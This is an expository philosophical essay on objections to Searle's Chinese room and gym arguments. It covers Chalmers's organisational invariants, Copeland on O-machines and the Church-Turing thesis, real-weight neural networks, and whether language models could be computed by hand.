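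Searle welcomed the three rooms, but they do not save the gym argument. Harnad rejected that argument because the crowd might well understand Chinese, and nobody could find out without being the crowd. He therefore makes Searle the whole system in the last room, so that Searle can report from the inside. Copeland's objection to the memorised rule book then applies, since something in Searle might understand Chinese even if Searle does not.

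Chalmers rejects the third premise. He argued in 1992 that meaning in a network belongs to patterns of activity spread over many units, and that a single unit is not supposed to mean anything, so it is no surprise if a player finds no meaning in his own list. Searle would answer that patterns produced by meaningless operations are meaningless too. Chalmers replies, much as Kurzweil does, that the same reasoning would count against brains.

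Chalmers's more general argument concerns what he calls organisational invariants, properties that a system keeps as long as the pattern of causal interaction among its parts stays the same. Digestion is not one of them, because if we kept replacing parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the stomach would eventually stop breaking down food. Chalmers argues that mental properties are organisational invariants, except where they depend on the system's surroundings, as knowledge does.

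For conscious experience, Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons a few at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If silicon made a difference to experience, the person's experiences would differ between two stages at which less than a tenth of the brain had changed. Suppose surgeons install both versions of the differing circuit in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might change an experience of red into one of blue. But the rest of the brain would go on exactly as before, so the person could not say or do anything to show that he had noticed. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the experience would not change. In a further version, little demons replace the neurons and then take over one another's work until only one demon is left, like the man in the Chinese room. The system as a whole would still have the experiences, and there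 is no reason to expect the demon to share them.

If Chalmers is right, the form of argument that Searle rejects is invalid for digestion but valid for most mental properties, provided the simulation preserves the causal pattern. A gym that simulated the network exactly would then understand Chinese if the network did. Chalmers's argument depends heavily on his view that noticing a change is a matter of causal role. Someone who thinks that noticing requires a conscious experience could say that the person does notice but cannot act on it. Chalmers objects that such noticing would have no effect on anything.

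In a later reply, *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) compares a mind to a furnace. A computer can simulate the causal structure of a furnace but does not implement it, because heating is a physical process, not a computational one. Harnad says the same of cognition. Chalmers would agree about the furnace, since he too thinks properties such as temperature depend on particular physical facts. But he denies that understanding is like heat in this respect, and Harnad's comparison does not establish that it is.

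## Whether a person could run any neural network by hand

Searle's gym argument and his serial argument both assume that people following rules could do everything a neural network does. The players in the gym do it together and the man in the room does it alone, but in both cases each step must be one that a person can take without understanding Chinese. Some critics of this assumption say that networks do not manipulate symbols, and others say that a network might do things that no rule-follower could reproduce, even with unlimited time. The second claim does not follow from the first, since someone could deny that the three threshold players manipulate symbols and still work out their results by hand.

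### Numbers and numerals

Churchland and Churchland regard networks as vector transformers and see manipulating symbols by rules as just one skill a network may or may not learn. They think the same of brains. A neuron's firing rate varies continuously with its inputs rather than switching between 0 and 1.

Copeland adds that networks operate on numbers rather than numerals. A numeral is a mark, such as "6", that stands for a number. A clerk who adds up weights on paper writes numerals, but a unit in a physical network just receives a certain amount of excitation. Copeland compares a network settling into a stable state to molten metal cooling into a lump. Engineers can make a network do symbolic computation, and even simulate an ordinary computer, but most networks at the time did not work that way.

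Copeland doubts that there are necessary and sufficient conditions for symbolic computation. He treats it as a family-resemblance concept, one whose instances resemble each other in overlapping ways without all sharing a single feature. Formulas of logic and strings of bits are clear cases of symbol structures. Shifting a string one place to the left and replacing a variable with a constant are clear cases of operations on them. We judge a new kind of machine by how closely it resembles these cases. The threshold players do not resemble them much, since they only add up amounts and compare the total with a threshold. Damper similarly says that nobody has defined computation in general in terms that everyone accepts, and that much of the quarrel over Searle is about how to define it.

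If networks are not symbol manipulators, Searle's arguments would prove more than he says they do. A connectionist could reject strong AI, which is a claim about manipulating formal symbols, and still believe that some network thinks. The gym argument, if sound, would refute that belief too. Searle therefore needs a premise that covers networks, but his first axiom mentions only computer programs.

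Searle replies that his argument "applies to any computational system", because formal computations alone cannot produce thoughts with meaning, "whether they are done in serial or in parallel". The rule "turn on if the total is at least 3" is formal in his sense, since it mentions neither meanings nor materials, and people with tokens can follow it as well as transistors can. So the difference between numbers and numerals does not exempt a network from his argument if the network is supposed to understand Chinese by computing alone. The difference could matter to someone who thinks the physical quantities themselves produce understanding, but Searle does not dispute that view.

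### Two meanings of "symbol"

Chalmers agrees that Searle's argument is aimed at networks too. He blames the confusion on the word "symbol", which can mean either an object that the rules of a computation operate on or an object that represents something. In traditional AI, the same object is a symbol in both senses. A programmer represents elephants with a token called ELEPHANT, which the rules move around. The token has no internal structure that matters, and the program would run just as well if the programmer had called it APPLE.

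In many networks, the rules operate on units and connections, but a concept such as "elephant" is represented by a pattern of activity across many units. Chalmers calls these systems subsymbolic because the computation happens below the level of representation. This classification doesn't depend on the hardware. A network with one unit for each concept is symbolic, and an ordinary computer is subsymbolic when it runs a network with distributed patterns.

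ELEPHANT could also be called a pattern, of perhaps eight bits in the computer's memory, but Chalmers answers that these bits always move together and that any other eight would do. In a distributed network, each unit has its own effects, and swapping the patterns for elephant and dog would stop the network from working properly. Similar things also have similar patterns, which helps the network handle new examples.

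Chalmers argues that Axiom 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, is false as it stands. He takes it to mean that no system that only follows rules can have mental content. But a brain follows the laws of physics and has mental content. He proposes a weaker principle, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics at the same level. This principle does not rule out semantics in distributed networks, because their syntax and semantics are at different levels.

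On Nute's reading of "not sufficient", however, Searle's claim requires only that syntax sometimes occurs without semantics, so the brain is not a counterexample to what Searle wrote. A brain that follows rules could have thoughts for some other reason. Chalmers is more persuasive about why the Chinese room seems convincing. The man finds no meaning in the symbols he handles, though they are supposed to have meanings, whereas nobody expected the individual units of a distributed network to have any. Chalmers admits that it is a mystery how meaning could arise from meaningless lower-level operations, but points out that brains present the same mystery.

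The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar position in his book *Microcognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about connectionist models. Clark defended microfunctionalism, the view that mental states depend on a system's functional organisation at a fine level of detail, about that of a neural network. He accepted that a system organised correctly only at a coarser level might feel nothing, but did not think this refuted functionalism in general.

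Microfunctionalism explains why a clerk with a card of questions and answers might understand nothing, but it does not rule out understanding in the gym. If each player does the work of one unit, the gym has the same fine-grained organisation as the network, and Clark would have to say it has the same mental states. Neither he nor Chalmers gives any reason to think people could not carry out the steps.

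### What the Church-Turing thesis says

Searle thinks it is obvious that a digital computer could simulate a brain. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he says that according to Church's thesis, a computer can simulate anything that has "a precise enough characterization as a set of steps", and so it can simulate the operations of the brain.

The thesis, now usually called the Church-Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a human clerk could do by rote with pencil and paper, given unlimited time and patience. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 and modelled on such a clerk. It has a tape divided into squares, and it can move the tape one square left or right, read a symbol, write a symbol, change its internal state and halt. A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine.

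*Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* argues that the Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a clerk can compute. A machine might have a basic operation that no clerk could perform, and the thesis does not imply that a Turing machine could simulate it. Copeland calls it the Church-Turing fallacy to assume otherwise, and finds this mistake on both sides of the debate. Churchland and Churchland, for example, wrote that a standard digital computer with enough memory and time "can display any systematic pattern of responses to the environment whatsoever", though Turing had proved that it cannot. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland adds that neither Turing nor Church ever claimed that Turing machines can compute whatever any machine can.

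Copeland applied this to the Chinese room in 2002. The thesis does not guarantee that a universal Turing machine can simulate every machine or every brain, because some might have basic operations that are not clerical routines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives randomness as an example, since brains probably have some genuine randomness and computers usually only imitate it. But Searle could give the man in the room dice, so an example from Turing is better.

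### O-machines

Some Turing machines eventually halt, and others run forever. Suppose a clerk wants to know whether a certain machine will halt when given a certain number. He can follow the machine's steps. If it halts, he has his answer, but if it never halts, he may continue forever without finding out.

No Turing machine can answer all such questions correctly. If one could, we could use it to build another machine, D. Given the number of any machine, D would find out whether that machine halts when given its own number, then run forever if it does and halt if it doesn't. Given its own number, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible.

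In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described O-machines, which are Turing machines with at least one extra basic operation. This operation solves problems that no Turing machine can solve in general, such as whether a given Turing machine will halt. Turing called the part that performs it an oracle and did not say how it might work. The O-machine writes a question on the tape and enters a special state, and the oracle then puts it into one state for "yes" or another for "no". Otherwise, the O-machine follows a finite program like any Turing machine.

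Copeland points out that an O-machine's program is as formal as any other, and that its description does not specify the hardware. The theory that the brain is an O-machine would therefore be a kind of functionalism. But the man in the Chinese room could not work through the program by hand, so Searle could not use the room to refute this theory.

Searle might put an oracle in the room. The man would write down each question, feed it into the oracle and read the answer, and he would still understand no Chinese. But the oracle would be doing part of the processing, and the man could not memorise the oracle and work outdoors. Searle would have to infer from the man's lack of understanding that the whole system does not understand Chinese either, and he could no longer defend that inference by saying that the system is inside the man.

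In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, Sprevak (2007) also argues that the thesis does not justify Searle's assumption that the room can run any program, and that the assumption is false. According to *Kineska soba i identitet programa* (2017), an article about his criticism, Sprevak, unlike other critics, agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese. He concludes that understanding might still consist in running a program, which is consistent with Searle's argument if the room cannot run that program.

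Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, object that the thesis covers only calculations whose input is complete at the start. Modern programs receive new input as they run, consult clocks and may change their own instructions. This is a good reason not to rely on the thesis, but it does not rule out a person running such programs. People outside the room could interrupt the man with new symbols or new rules, and he could have a clock on the wall.

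### Weights with endless digits

A network might have the power of an O-machine without a separate oracle. In 1994 the mathematicians Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks with a fixed, finite number of units, whose connections can form loops and which can run for as many steps as necessary. If every weight is a fraction of two whole numbers, these networks can compute only what Turing machines can. They proved that if the weights can be any real numbers, then for any way of sorting strings of 0s and 1s into "yes" and "no", some network can do it, though it may need time that grows exponentially with the length of the string. Even in polynomial time, some of these networks can do things that no Turing machine can.

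The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. All the questions about whether machines halt could be put in a numbered list, and the binary digits of a single weight could give the answers in order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a simplified version, the network reads the digits by doubling. If the weight begins 0.011, doubling it gives 0.11, and the 0 before the point means that the first answer is no. Doubling again gives 1.1, so the second answer is yes. The network then subtracts the 1 and doubles again to read the next digit.

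Probably nothing physical could use such a weight. Anyone setting it would need to have the answers already. Physical quantities are also noisy, and each doubling doubles the error. An error of one part in a billion grows to about the size of a whole answer after 30 doublings, because 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion.

Searle could also reply by citing another of Siegelmann and Sontag's findings, that only a limited number of digits affect the result of a calculation of a given length. A person who had those digits on paper could therefore follow the network through any conversation that ends. He would have to be given the digits because he could not work them out himself, just as the man in the Chinese room is given a rule book he could not have written.

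Copeland regards it as an empirical question whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. He recalls that Turing, when asked whether a universal machine could be built, answered that it would have to be as big as the Albert Hall. Engineers later built electronic computers on the same principles. But saying that a brain might be an O-machine does not show that it is one. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is meant to rule out Turing machines, but he admits that it would count equally against O-machines and ever more powerful machines. Copeland suspects that the argument proves too much. So Searle is wrong to think that logic guarantees his premise, but there is little evidence that the premise is false of brains.

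### Language models

The premise is true of present language models. They are neural networks that run on digital chips, with weights of limited precision. Copeland notes that a human clerk could carry out every basic operation of an ordinary digital computer. Someone with a copy of a model's weights could therefore calculate its replies by hand.

Running a language model by hand would take a long time. A model with three billion weights needs roughly six billion multiplications and additions to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. At one operation per second, a person working without sleep would need about 190 years per token. Three million players with a thousand weights each could do it in a little over half an hour, not counting the time needed to pass results to each other. When the model chooses at random among likely tokens, the players could roll dice.

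So nobody can defend a language model against Searle by saying that it does something no person following rules could do. One can still follow Chalmers and say that its representations are patterns spread over many units. The players' ignorance of Chinese is also no better evidence about whether the whole gym understands Chinese than it was in 1990.

But Searle's step from the gym to the network is easier to defend in this case. Copeland objected that a feasible gym would be too crude a simulation, but if the three million players perform every multiplication and addition that the model requires, they carry out the same computation. If the gym did not understand Chinese, then the model would not understand it just by performing that computation. Searle would still have to show that the gym does not understand Chinese.

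In 2001 Damper dismissed the Chinese room as science fiction because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was far beyond existing technology. Language models have since made this objection obsolete. Their fluency does not refute Searle, though, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers would be as good as a native speaker's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead concludes that if a system used language as well as people do in every context, and a thought experiment still implied that it did not "really" understand, then real understanding would be undetectable and would make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle had answered a similar objection in 1980 by saying that the issue is what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but it leaves him without a test that a critic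 could apply to the gym.

Asking a model whether it understands language does not give good evidence, since the man in the Chinese room could pass out the symbols for either answer without knowing what they meant. According to the encyclopedia, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, and then, when asked about Searle's argument, that it did not truly understand meaning.
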